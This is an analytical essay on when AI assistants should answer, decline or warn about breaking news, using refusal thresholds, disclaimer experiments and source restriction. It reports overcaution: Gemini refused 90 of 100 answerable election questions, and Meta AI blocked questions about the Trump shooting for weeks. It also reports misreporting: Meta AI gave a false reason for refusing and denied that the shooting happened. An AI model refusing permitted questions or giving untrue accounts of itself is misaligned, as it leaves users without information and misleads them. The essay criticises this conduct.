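On average, answering is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. The assistant should answer only if this is more than a refusal is worth:

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* > *V*

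Solving for *p* gives the lowest confidence at which answering makes sense:

*p* > (*c* + *V*) / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose the benefit of naming the right suspect is 1 and the harm of naming the wrong one is 9. If a user who gets no answer neither gains nor loses, *V* is 0 and the threshold is 0.90.

Now suppose that users who get no answer look elsewhere, and that 30% find the right name, 30% come to believe a wrong one, and the rest give up. *V* is then 0.3 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.4, and the threshold falls to (9 − 2.4)/10 = 0.66. An assistant that was 75% sure should therefore name the suspect in this case, but not if *V* were zero.

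More extreme numbers give an absurd result. If 80% of the users who got no answer were misled and 10% found the truth, *V* would be −7.1 and the threshold 0.19, so the assistant should name a suspect even if that person is probably innocent. This result comes from treating a bare refusal as the only alternative. The assistant could also explain that the police have named nobody and that the names online come from anonymous posts. If this cut the share of misled users to 5%, with 30% still finding the truth, *V* would be −0.15 and the threshold about 0.89. *V* should therefore be the value of the best refusal available, and the assistant should decline more often when it can give a more helpful refusal.

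The threshold also depends on whose mistakes count. A developer that counts only its own product's errors will ignore the people misled elsewhere. In the original example, it would set *V* at 0.3 and require 93% confidence before answering. Under the example's assumptions, this leaves people worse off overall. But a developer can reasonably give its own errors some extra weight, since a wrong name from a popular assistant reaches far more people than one on an obscure website.

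For other questions, the formula supports answering even when the evidence is weak. For example, someone near a wildfire may ask whether there is an evacuation order, and the assistant may find only a single local post reporting one. Driving away unnecessarily does much less harm than staying in the path of a fire. With *b* at 9, *c* at 1 and *V* at 0, the threshold is only 0.10, so the assistant should pass on the report and say where it came from.

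In a data void, *p* is the hardest quantity to estimate, because twenty pages copied from one Facebook post look like twenty pieces of evidence. For a suspect's name, a crude rule would probably work better than a calculation: the assistant gives no name until the police or a court has released it, or a news outlet has reported it and attributed it to them.

### Four ways of declining

The table shows how an assistant might respond when someone asks, an hour after a hypothetical attack, who did it and how many people died.

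| Way of declining | What the user gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | A reply that the assistant can't discuss the attack | It holds back what is already known |
| Partial refusal | Police have confirmed three deaths but have not named a suspect | The assistant has to separate settled facts from open ones |
| Withheld AI summary | The search engine's links, with no answer above them | The links may be bad too |
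| Deferral | Police will hold a briefing at 6 pm, so ask again after that | Often nobody has announced a time |

Under the formula, an assistant can answer part of a question and decline the rest, because each claim has its own *p*, *b* and *c*. Once news outlets had confirmed Kirk's death, an assistant could have stated it with confidence and still declined to name the killer.

Withholding a summary suits search engines because they can still show a page of links, but a chatbot that withholds its answer leaves the user with nothing. In NPR's test, ordinary links did better than the summaries above them, which supports withholding the summary. In a data void, however, where little reliable information exists, the links may all be spam.

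A deferral gives the user a reason to wait, which should raise *V*. If nobody has announced a time, the assistant can still say what usually happens, for example that families generally publish an obituary within a week. An assistant that can send notifications could check again itself. Neither Meta AI nor Gemini, whose refusals in 2024 are the best documented, told users when to come back.

### Meta AI and the shooting of Donald Trump

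After a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, on 13 July 2024, Meta programmed its assistant, Meta AI, not to answer questions about the shooting and to reply that it couldn't provide any information. Kaplan (2024), Meta's vice president for global policy, wrote in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that the company did this to keep the assistant from giving incorrect information amid enormous confusion and many conspiracy theories, including claims that the shooting never happened.

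This was defensible for the first hour or two, but Meta kept the block in place far too long. PolitiFact (2024), an American fact-checking organisation, describes a screenshot posted on 28 July, fifteen days after the shooting. When the user asked about the assassination attempt, Meta AI replied that it couldn't help and didn't always have the most up-to-date information. It then gave the same user a detailed answer about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, which Harris had announced on 21 July. Anyone comparing the two replies could see that a lack of recent information was not the real reason for the refusal.

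Kaplan admitted that Meta should have updated the replies sooner. In a small number of cases, Meta AI had also given wrong answers, including that the shooting hadn't happened. Kaplan called these hallucinations, the industry's word for false output from a model. In another screenshot that PolitiFact describes, Meta AI called the assassination attempt "a fictional event" after a user asked why it had so much information about Harris's campaign and none about the shooting.

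Kaplan doesn't explain how an assistant that was supposed to stay silent about the shooting came to deny it. The block probably caught direct questions but missed some worded differently. Those questions would have gone to a model that had no record of the shooting in its training data, and this user was asking it to explain the gap. Anthropic's later instruction to Claude not to deny events after its knowledge cutoff would have covered such a case.

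The refusal also had political consequences. On 30 July, Trump urged supporters to "go after Meta and Google", accusing both companies of trying to rig the election. Google's autocomplete had suggested no searches about the shooting. Google said its protections against predictions about political violence were out of date. Experts told PolitiFact that they didn't believe either company was deliberately favouring a candidate. But people who get no answer about the biggest news story in the country will look for a reason, and the reason Meta AI gave was plainly untrue.

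By that evening, it was practically certain that the shooting had happened, and only details such as the motive were still unsettled. Meta treated the whole subject as unsettled. In a partial refusal, its assistant would have confirmed the shooting and declined to speculate about the rest.

### Gemini and the elections of 2024

Google used a much broader refusal that year, limiting what Gemini would say about elections in India, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In the ten days before the British general election, Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen asked Gemini, ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity 100 questions about it (*How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks*, 2024).

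Gemini answered ten of the 100 questions. It gave one of three stock replies to the other 90, and all three suggested trying Google Search. All the questions had verifiable answers, which the researchers took from fact-checkers, official bodies and news organisations. Forty-five were about basic facts such as the date of the election or the number of seats in the House of Commons, so Gemini must have declined at least 35 of those.

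Gemini doesn't seem to have gained accuracy in return. Two of its ten answers were wrong and another was only partly right, while ChatGPT-4o got 8 of the 100 questions wrong and Perplexity got 13. Ten answers are too few for a precise comparison.

The formula can also show when refusing every question would have been better than answering every one. A right answer scores 1, and a partly right answer or a refusal scores 0. ChatGPT-4o gave 78 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so answering was worthwhile unless a wrong answer did almost ten times as much harm as a right one did good. Perplexity gave 83 right answers and 13 wrong ones, so its threshold was lower, at about six times. Perplexity was right more often, but ChatGPT-4o would be the safer choice where mistakes do serious harm.

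The harm a wrong answer can do varies greatly within a single election. Someone given a wrong date could lose the chance to vote. Another question was whether Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, had abseiled down a building during the campaign, and a wrong answer to that would hardly matter. Google's policy did not distinguish between these questions.

Experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and others give some idea of what happens when a chatbot sends people to a search engine. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 UK residents research topics such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, to almost the same extent. The search group took about two minutes longer.

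On well-covered subjects, then, a determined user loses very little when an assistant refuses to answer. But Luettgau and colleagues asked their participants to do research, whereas someone who gets a stock reply from Gemini may just give up. The study's topics also had years of reliable coverage. After a sudden death, a search leads to the same poor pages that made the assistant abstain, and Aslett and colleagues found that searching can make people more likely to believe a false story. *V* is therefore probably lowest in a data void, where the assistant is also least likely to be right.

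### Fewer refusals and more false claims

Chatbots refused to answer much less often over the following year. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares audits of ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The share of prompts that got no answer fell from 31% to 0%, while the share of responses containing false claims rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff".

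For every 100 prompts, the chatbots gave 31 fewer refusals, 17 more false answers and 14 more answers that didn't repeat the false claim. This change did slightly more harm than good if a false answer does as much harm as a sound one does good, and far more harm than good if a false answer does nine times as much harm, as in the example of the suspect.

These figures don't prove that dropping refusals caused the rise. In 2024, about 26% of answers (18 of every 69) repeated the false claim. If the chatbots had kept that error rate and stopped refusing, false answers would have risen to 26% of all responses, not 35%. Something else must explain the other nine points. The prompts that chatbots used to refuse may have been harder than average, or the claims NewsGuard tested in 2025 may have been more convincing.

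Web search may also explain the rise in false claims. Axios notes that developers gave chatbots access to the web over the same period, so the audits can't separate the effect of answering more often from the effect of reading unreliable pages. Claude's rate of false claims stayed the same while Gemini's rose from 7% to 17%, which suggests that the rise was not inevitable, although Axios doesn't report how often each refused in 2024. A fairer test would give the same prompts to the same models under all four combinations of search on or off and refusals allowed or forbidden.

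The rates also overstate the danger to ordinary users, because NewsGuard wrote some of the prompts to get around the chatbots' safeguards. And NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells data and services to companies that want to avoid unreliable information, and it invites readers of the audit to ask about working with it. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a good reason to replicate them independently.

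### How often current models guess

An assistant can abstain at the right moments only if its model recognises what it doesn't know. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its method:

1. A model gets difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering.
2. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.
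3. A second model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.
4. The guessing rate, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, is the number of incorrect replies divided by the number of all replies that weren't fully correct.

A model that gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 30 therefore has a guessing rate of 10/40, or 25%.

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next models guessed slightly more often, at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (mid-November 2026).

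These rates can change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had cut the rate from 92% to 51%. In late October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed test questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so scores from before then aren't strictly comparable with newer ones.

A model can guess rarely and still know very little. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest guessing rate, 8%, on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right, 79%, but its published scores imply that it guesses on about 57% of the rest.

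The test has 3,000 questions and doesn't allow search or other tools, according to Artificial Analysis's description of the methodology. The results are therefore most relevant to failures like ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture, which it apparently produced from training data alone. They are much less relevant to an assistant that has searched for Tobias Wrenfield and found three spam obituaries, because a model that readily admits gaps in its memory might still treat those pages as reliable and cite them. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that is good at recognizing what it doesn't know will also be better at deciding when to search. That would help with sudden events, but they didn't test it.

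### Accuracy and the share answered

An assistant can avoid every wrong answer by refusing every question. The main score in AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals. In 2025, a model that declined everything would have come fourth out of 37 entries. A test of abstaining therefore has to report both the share of questions an assistant answered and its accuracy on them.

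If the assistant attaches a confidence level to each answer, a tester can vary the threshold below which it declines and plot accuracy against the share of questions answered. The assistant might answer 20% of the questions at a threshold of 0.95, 35% at 0.90, and all of them at zero. If its confidence is informative, accuracy will be highest at the strictest threshold and fall as it answers more questions. If accuracy stays flat, the assistant is declining more or less at random.

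Artificial Analysis's published scores allow one such point to be calculated for each of four models, with partly correct answers excluded from the share answered. The last two columns show what each model would score on 100 questions if a right answer counts as 1 and a refusal as 0.

| Model | Share answered | Accuracy on those | Value if an error costs 1 | Value if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
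| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 96% | 46 | About 30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63% | 93% | 54 | About 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 79% | 48 | About −90 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91% | 87% | 67 | About −30 |

Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 on both measures, but the choice between Fable 5.2 and the two Gemini models depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 1, Fable 5.2 is clearly the best. If it is 9, both Claude models would do better to refuse every question, and Argon ranks first despite getting the fewest right. The instructions don't state how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and the ranking might change if they did.

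The British election questions give three more points, of which Gemini's is the lowest on both measures.

The plot doesn't show whether a refusal was justified, so a tester also has to count wrongful refusals, where the assistant declines although an authoritative source has already published the answer. By this definition, all 90 of Gemini's refusals were wrongful, and so was Meta AI's on 28 July. The tester should divide the count by the number of questions that had a published answer when they were asked, since an assistant shouldn't lose marks for declining the others. When an assistant declines only part of a question, the tester has to mark each claim separately.

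Refusing to answer a question about a new event can be right one day and wrongful the next, so the tester needs to know when the first authoritative account appeared. If Wrenfield's former pupil asks on Friday night whether he is dead, the assistant is right not to say yes or no. If it still declines on Wednesday, after the funeral home has posted its notice, the refusal is wrongful, even if it happened because the assistant's search missed the notice.

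## Does it help to warn that a story is new or unconfirmed?

An assistant that finds only doubtful reports can still pass them on with a warning. Chatbots already show the same disclaimer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", under every answer. A user who sees it under both a recipe and a report of a shooting can't tell from it which to doubt. An assistant can instead warn about a specific claim, for example by saying that the only pages reporting Tobias Wrenfield's death all repeat a single Facebook post.

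Experiments give standing disclaimers little support. More specific warnings have done better, but those experiments didn't involve an assistant answering questions about breaking news.

### What a specific warning contains

In a good warning, the assistant gives the user five pieces of information:

- **The time of the newest source.** Someone who reads the answer three hours later can then see that it is out of date.
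- **Who is making the claim.** Ten websites that copied one post count as one source.
- **What is unconfirmed.** The event itself may be certain while its cause is a guess.
- **What would settle the question.** This might be a police statement or a family's announcement.
- **When to ask again.**

Suppose there is an explosion at a fuel depot in the invented town of Marrow Quay at 6:50 pm, and the fire service confirms it. An anonymous post blames a bomb and claims 12 deaths, and four websites copy it. At 7:40 pm, someone asks an assistant what happened and whether it was a bomb. A poor answer would be:

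> A large explosion at the Marrow Quay fuel depot has killed at least 12 people. A bomb reportedly caused the blast, and emergency services are at the scene. This is a developing story and details may change.

A better one would be:

> The fire service has confirmed an explosion at the Marrow Quay fuel depot at about 6:50 pm. It has not given a cause or said whether anyone was hurt. The claim that it was a bomb comes from one anonymous post, which four websites have repeated. The newest report I found is from 7:25 pm. Investigators may need days to establish the cause, but the fire service plans an update at 9 pm, so you can ask me again after that.

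The better answer starts with the one fact that an authoritative source has confirmed, and names that source. It drops "massive" because nobody has reported the size of the explosion. It still mentions the bomb because the user asked about it, but drops "reports indicate", which made one post sound like several. It leaves out the death toll because the user hadn't mentioned it, and even a hedged version would have introduced a new rumour.

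The poor answer included the warning "details may change", but this applied equally to the explosion, which was certain, and the bomb, which was a guess. The better answer replaces the warning with two times, 7:25 and 9 pm. It is about twice as long, which is a drawback for someone reading on a phone.

### Why the warning should come early

In NPR's test, Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France began, "The claim comes from a report by French magazine Le Point in 2025". The story actually came from a video that impersonated the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it. Meta AI did not mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats".

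Anyone who stopped reading after the first paragraph would have believed a respected magazine had reported the story. Morgan Wack told NPR that such a caveat was better than none, but doubted that it did much good after so many lines of disinformation.

Moving the caveat to the top would not have been enough, because a reader who trusted Le Point could reasonably have ignored it. Magazines often report things that governments haven't confirmed. The user needed to know that Le Point had never published the story, which Meta AI might have discovered by looking for the original article.

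An early warning is also more likely than a late one to be included when someone shares part of an answer. A late warning can be lost, like the attribution at the end of Newsweek's headline about Sutherland Springs.

Direct evidence about where to put a disclaimer is weak. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer at the top, at the end, or not included. Participants then rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and its placement made no significant difference. But they rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.26 for a banner at the top, so the ratings can't be a very good measure of influence.

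### Experiments with search engines and social media

*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest comparison between a simple warning and a detailed one. The researchers had 3,600 people, mostly Americans, use a mock search engine to research the candidates for British prime minister in 2015. For two-thirds of the participants, the pages that favoured one candidate came first. The researchers then measured how much the number of people who would vote for that candidate rose.

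| Warning | Rise in votes for the favoured candidate |
|---|---|
| None | 39.0% |
| A banner naming the candidate whom the ranking favoured | 22.1% |
| The same banner, plus a mark beside each result showing whom it favoured | 13.8% |

The banner alone removed about 43% of the effect, and the banner and marks together removed about 65%. Even the banner was quite specific, since it named the candidate. The warnings were about biased rankings rather than new stories. Most participants were also judging politicians from another country, so the results may apply better to unfamiliar names than to subjects on which people already have firm opinions.

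Ludolph, Allam and Schulz (2016) found in *Manipulating Google's Knowledge Graph Box to Counter Biased Information Processing* that a vaguer warning had no significant effect on people's knowledge or attitudes. They asked 279 people to spend ten minutes searching for information about vaccination, with results split equally between sites for and against it. Some participants saw a box warning that they would find false or misleading information on the subject.

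By contrast, people who saw a clear definition of vaccination in the same box scored 1.18 points higher on a nine-question test than people who saw a definition full of technical terms. Each of the six groups had 50 people or fewer, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the warning. Ludolph and colleagues suggest that the warning failed because it didn't advise people how to recognise or deal with misleading pages.

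The notice Google shows when search results are changing did no better. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, tested it on 1,200 people, using Covid-19 questions on which medical sources disagreed. The notice didn't change how much people trusted the results. A stronger banner, which the researchers wrote to warn that the sources' reputations were unknown, lowered trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47 on a five-point scale. Too few people rated the false results to show whether the banner lowered trust in those too.

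Williams-Ceci and colleagues' description of this as a backfire effect is debatable, because they had deliberately paired every result with an obscure website. People therefore had some reason to trust the results less once the banner drew attention to this. After a death, when most results are spam from unknown sites, the same caution would be useful. But a small funeral home's site is also unknown to most people, so a banner over the whole page would cast doubt on its death notice too. An assistant can avoid this by warning about particular sources.

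Many warnings end by telling people to check for themselves. Aslett and colleagues give good reason to be careful with this advice. In their first experiment, people judged news articles within 48 hours of publication, and those encouraged to search online first were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false article as true. Across all five experiments, the increase ranged from 5.7 to 10.7 points. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly judged an article false changed their answer to true after searching.

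Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. Part of the problem was what people typed. When they pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other searches. An assistant should therefore name a place to check, such as the fire service's page, instead of telling users to look the story up.

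Labels on social media posts have a better record. *Online misinformation warning labels work despite distrust of fact-checkers* (2024) reports 21 experiments in which labels made people less likely to believe or share posts marked as false, even among people who strongly distrusted fact-checkers. But a fact-checker has to determine that a claim is false before applying such a label, so the result may not hold for unconfirmed claims.

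### Experiments with chatbots

Standing disclaimers don't help AI users much either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people using AI advice and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. It describes a trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In a study by Bo and colleagues, 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI help. A disclaimer reduced their reliance on bad advice in some conditions, but it generally didn't make them better at deciding when to rely on the AI.

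In the largest experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and others wrong. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as "30%" or a sentence advising them to double-check because few sources gave the same instructions. People rated the accuracy of answers with high-confidence signs an average of 3.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 for answers with low-confidence signs. The difference was about the same for right and wrong answers.

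The experiment by Warren and colleagues shows that people react only slightly to a sign of doubt. Even when answers carried one, people rated them, on average, as more accurate than not. This doesn't prove that such signs are useless, because the researchers assigned them at random, so nobody could have used them to pick out the wrong answers.

One reason may be that people disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A statement such as "The fire service has not given a cause" is much harder to misread than "30% confident".

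Signs of doubt seem to help more when they are informative. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which users judged a model's accuracy better when its wording matched its internal confidence. In a study by Kim and colleagues, links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. This is a reason to link to the source of a claim rather than explain at length why it might be true.

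The format of a warning can also have unwanted effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual tokens (words or parts of words) in the text made people agree with the AI more. A more structured display made them click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the AI's account of its uncertainty. Less searching might do no harm in a data void, where a search mostly finds spam, but it would matter more if an official statement had just appeared and the assistant had missed it.

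All of this evidence may not apply to the early window, because the plant, physics and drug questions had settled answers that a doubtful user could look up. An hour after an explosion, nobody knows the cause, so a user can't look it up.

### Objections to warnings

Readers may skip a warning. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes interviews with 20 people who used AI for news. They knew the answers were imperfect but found them too convenient to give up. They also scanned the citations for trusted names such as CNN, often without clicking the links. People who read like this will probably ignore small print, but a warning within the answer itself is harder to ignore. If they read the better answer about Marrow Quay to find out whether it was a bomb, they will learn that the bomb claim comes from one anonymous post.

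Warnings can also become less effective if they appear all the time. An assistant can limit this by warning only about claims that no authoritative source has settled yet. Google's notices were too rare to have this problem.

But warning selectively requires an assistant to recognise when its evidence is weak. According to CJR, the Tow Center has found that AI answers often sound certain when they are wrong and tentative when they are right. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) summarises earlier research in which models were less accurate when they expressed certainty. One likely cause is that people prefer confident answers, and developers train models on those preferences. An assistant would be safer basing its warnings on things it can check, such as how many independent sources it found and when they published, than on how confident its draft sounds.

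Some users may even trust a claim more because of a disclaimer. One of Todkar's participants said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. This added trust is harmless if the user is trusting an accurate description of the evidence, but not if "may be inaccurate" makes a made-up report of a bomb more believable.

The hardest objection to answer is that an assistant still spreads a rumour when it repeats it with a warning. People told that an anonymous post reported a bomb may remember the bomb and forget the source. The risk is smaller when the user has already heard the rumour and wants to know whether it is true. When someone only asks what happened, the assistant can leave the rumour out, unless ignoring it could be dangerous, as with an unconfirmed evacuation order. The objection seems right for accusations against a named person, such as the man Grok wrongly named as Charlie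 Kirk's killer, so the assistant should withhold the name rather than give it and add "unconfirmed".

### Does readers' confidence match the evidence?

A warning works if it brings readers' confidence in a claim closer to what the evidence justifies. Lowering belief isn't enough, because a warning that made people doubt everything would do that too.

To measure this, a tester could collect claims from the first hours of many events and record what evidence supported each one at the time. Aslett and colleagues similarly had six professional fact-checkers rate each article while participants were judging it. The fact-checkers could answer "could not determine", which will often be the right rating for an early report. Once the facts are known, the tester would calculate how many claims with each kind of support turned out to be true. Separate groups of readers would see the same answer with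 or without a warning and estimate the chance that the claim is true.

The table shows how invented results might look.

| Support for the claim | Turned out true | Readers' confidence, no warning | With a standing disclaimer | With a specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One anonymous post | 50% | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Official confirmation | 98% | 85% | 75% | 90% |
| Average gap between confidence and truth | | 21.5 points | 21.5 points | 6.5 points |

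The standing disclaimer lowers readers' confidence in every claim by ten points. This brings their confidence closer to what is warranted for the anonymous posts but further from it for the confirmed claims, so the average gap doesn't change. The disclaimer would have looked effective in a test that used only false stories.

The tester therefore needs both true and false stories, and has to consider how well supported each one was at the time. If half of the claims from anonymous posts turn out to be true, readers should have been about 50% confident in each one, because nobody could yet tell the true ones from the false ones. A warning that lowers belief in a true story has failed if an authoritative source had already confirmed the story, but not if it was still unconfirmed.

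Asking the same readers again a week later would test the objection about rumours. If they remember the bomb but not where the claim came from, their confidence may have risen without any new evidence. The tester would also need to question people who never saw the assistant's answer, because both groups may have read other reports in the meantime.

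## Should an assistant use only trusted sources while a story is new?

While a story is new, an assistant can limit its reading to sources it has reason to trust, instead of repeating doubtful claims with a warning about how weak they are. This can work well once a trusted source has published something, but after a death like Tobias Wrenfield's, that may take days.

A fixed list of approved sites is a poor rule for most sudden events. An assistant would do better to accept a claim from any source in a position to know that particular fact, or from several sources that learned it independently.

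### Four kinds of restriction

An allow-list limits an assistant to answering from a fixed list of sites. A block-list lets it read any site except those listed. Reliability ranking lets it search the whole web but places better sources higher in the results. A confirmation rule requires a set number of independent sources to have reported a claim before the assistant states it as fact.

| Restriction | Who decides | What happens if no trusted source has reported |
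|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | The developer, or the company that deploys the assistant | The search finds nothing about the event |
| Block-list | The same companies, sometimes using ratings they buy | The assistant reads whatever unlisted sites have published, including new spam sites |
| Reliability ranking | Whoever assigns the scores | The least bad page comes first, however bad it is |
| Confirmation rule | The developer sets the number, and the assistant judges which sources are independent | The assistant can say that it found only one source |

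Developers who build on commercial models can already restrict which domains a web search uses. OpenAI lets them limit a search to as many as 100 domains, but sets no such limit by default. Anthropic accepts a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both in one request. If an organisation has set its own list, a single request can narrow that list but not widen it.

An allow-list of 100 domains may be enough for an assistant that answers programming questions, but a news list of that size would leave out the funeral home in Wrenfield's town. An allow-list can also lead to a false denial. If the search finds nothing and the assistant falls back on its training data, it may answer that Wrenfield is alive. The assistant should take an empty search to mean only that no listed source has reported his death.

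Block-lists can let blocked sites through. A developer reports in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that blocked sites still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests.

Ranking usually multiplies a source's reliability score by how closely the page matches the query. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this with a reliability score for each type of source. Suppose a spam obituary matches at 0.9 and has a reliability of 0.2, while the funeral home's notice matches at 0.7 and has a reliability of 0.9. The notice ranks first, with a score of 0.63 against 0.18. Before the notice exists, the spam page still ranks first, so the assistant also needs a minimum score below which it ignores a page. The method reduced the retrieval of planted pages in the paper's test, but that test used only 120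 documents, all about health.

### Why three pages may count as one

Suppose that the odds that a rumoured death is real are 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance. Suppose also that a report of the death is five times as likely to appear if the person has died as if they haven't. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by five for each independent report. After *k* reports, the odds are:

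(1/4) × 5^*k*

One report makes the odds 1.25 to 1, or about 56%. Two independent reports give about 86%, and three give about 97%. But if the second and third pages copy the first, they would have appeared whether or not the first was right, so they add no evidence and the probability stays at about 56%. An assistant that mistook the copies for independent reports would put the probability at about 97% instead.

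The quality of each report matters too. Faisal Shah Khan published obituaries for names that were rising in searches, and searches can rise after a false rumour as well as a real death. A site like his might be only 1.2 times as likely to report a real death as an invented one. Three such sites, even if they worked independently, would raise the probability that the person had died from 20% to 30%. A local paper that calls the family before publishing might be 50 times as likely to report a real death as an invented one, so its report alone would raise the probability from 20% to 93%.

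A confirmation rule needs an exception for authoritative sources. If the police announce a death, the assistant doesn't need a second source, and twenty newspapers repeating the announcement add very little evidence.

### How to spot a copy

This problem arose in combining databases long before it arose in chatbots. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) describes five sources that list the employers of five researchers. A majority vote among the first three sources gets four employers right and ties on the fifth. The other two sources copy the third, including its mistakes, so a vote among all five sources gets three employers wrong.

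Dong and colleagues detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. A question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so sources that work separately will often agree on the truth but rarely make the same error. If two sites each get 80% of details right, and each detail has ten possible wrong answers, their formulas give a 0.4% chance that the sites will independently give the same wrong answer for a detail. If one site copies 80% of its details from the other, the chance is about 16%, or 40 times as high. Copying makes a shared right answer only 1.2 times as likely, so agreement on the truth is weak evidence of copying.

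Early on, an assistant can't identify most mistakes, but it can check a few details. If the school's staff list has Wrenfield teaching music and five obituaries call him a chemistry teacher, the obituaries almost certainly came from the same source.

Shared wording is the most obvious sign of copying, but a language model can easily reword a page. The six sites in the Secureworks case all worded the obituary differently, so an assistant should compare the pages' facts as well as their wording. It can also trace links and attributions to their origin, and count five articles that cite one Facebook post as one report. Publication times help to show who copied whom, but spammers can change the date on a page, so the time when a search engine first found it is better evidence.

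Methods for detecting copying between sites have limits. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared mistakes doesn't work when sites copy an accurate source, and that sites may copy indirectly or all copy a third site. Still, *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) cites tests in which detecting copies corrected half the errors made by simple voting or by weighing sources on accuracy alone. Detection made the process 10 to 100 times slower on a collection of 55 sources and 16,000 items, but an assistant usually has far less to compare.

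Detecting copies helps only if the model then discounts them, and models may not do this by themselves. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations, with each version attributed to an invented source. The models generally trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. But when a social media account's version appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's, even though both copies were attributed to the same account.

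When that version appeared only once, with the names of two accounts above it, the models still preferred the government's. This suggests that merging copies into a single entry before the model reads them would help, though Schuster and colleagues warn that removing duplicates is much harder with real pages than it was in their test. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. These were fairly old models answering multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning, so newer assistants may do better.

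### Curated evidence and fact-checking

The best evidence for restricting sources comes from *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, led by Matthew DeVerna of Stanford University, asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 political claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They then asked again after giving each model the most relevant summaries from a database of 24,451 PolitiFact articles.

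The table shows some of the results as macro F1 scores. For each of the six ratings, macro F1 combines how often the model was right when it gave that rating and how many of the claims that deserved the rating received it. The final score is the average across the six ratings, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Had web search | Score without the summaries | Score with six summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
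| GPT-4o | No | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o1 | No | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini Search | Yes | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o Search | Yes | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The summaries raised scores by an average of 233%, but most of the models in that average had no web search. The two OpenAI models that searched improved by 42% and 21%. Those gains are still substantial, and they are the relevant ones for an assistant that can already read the web.

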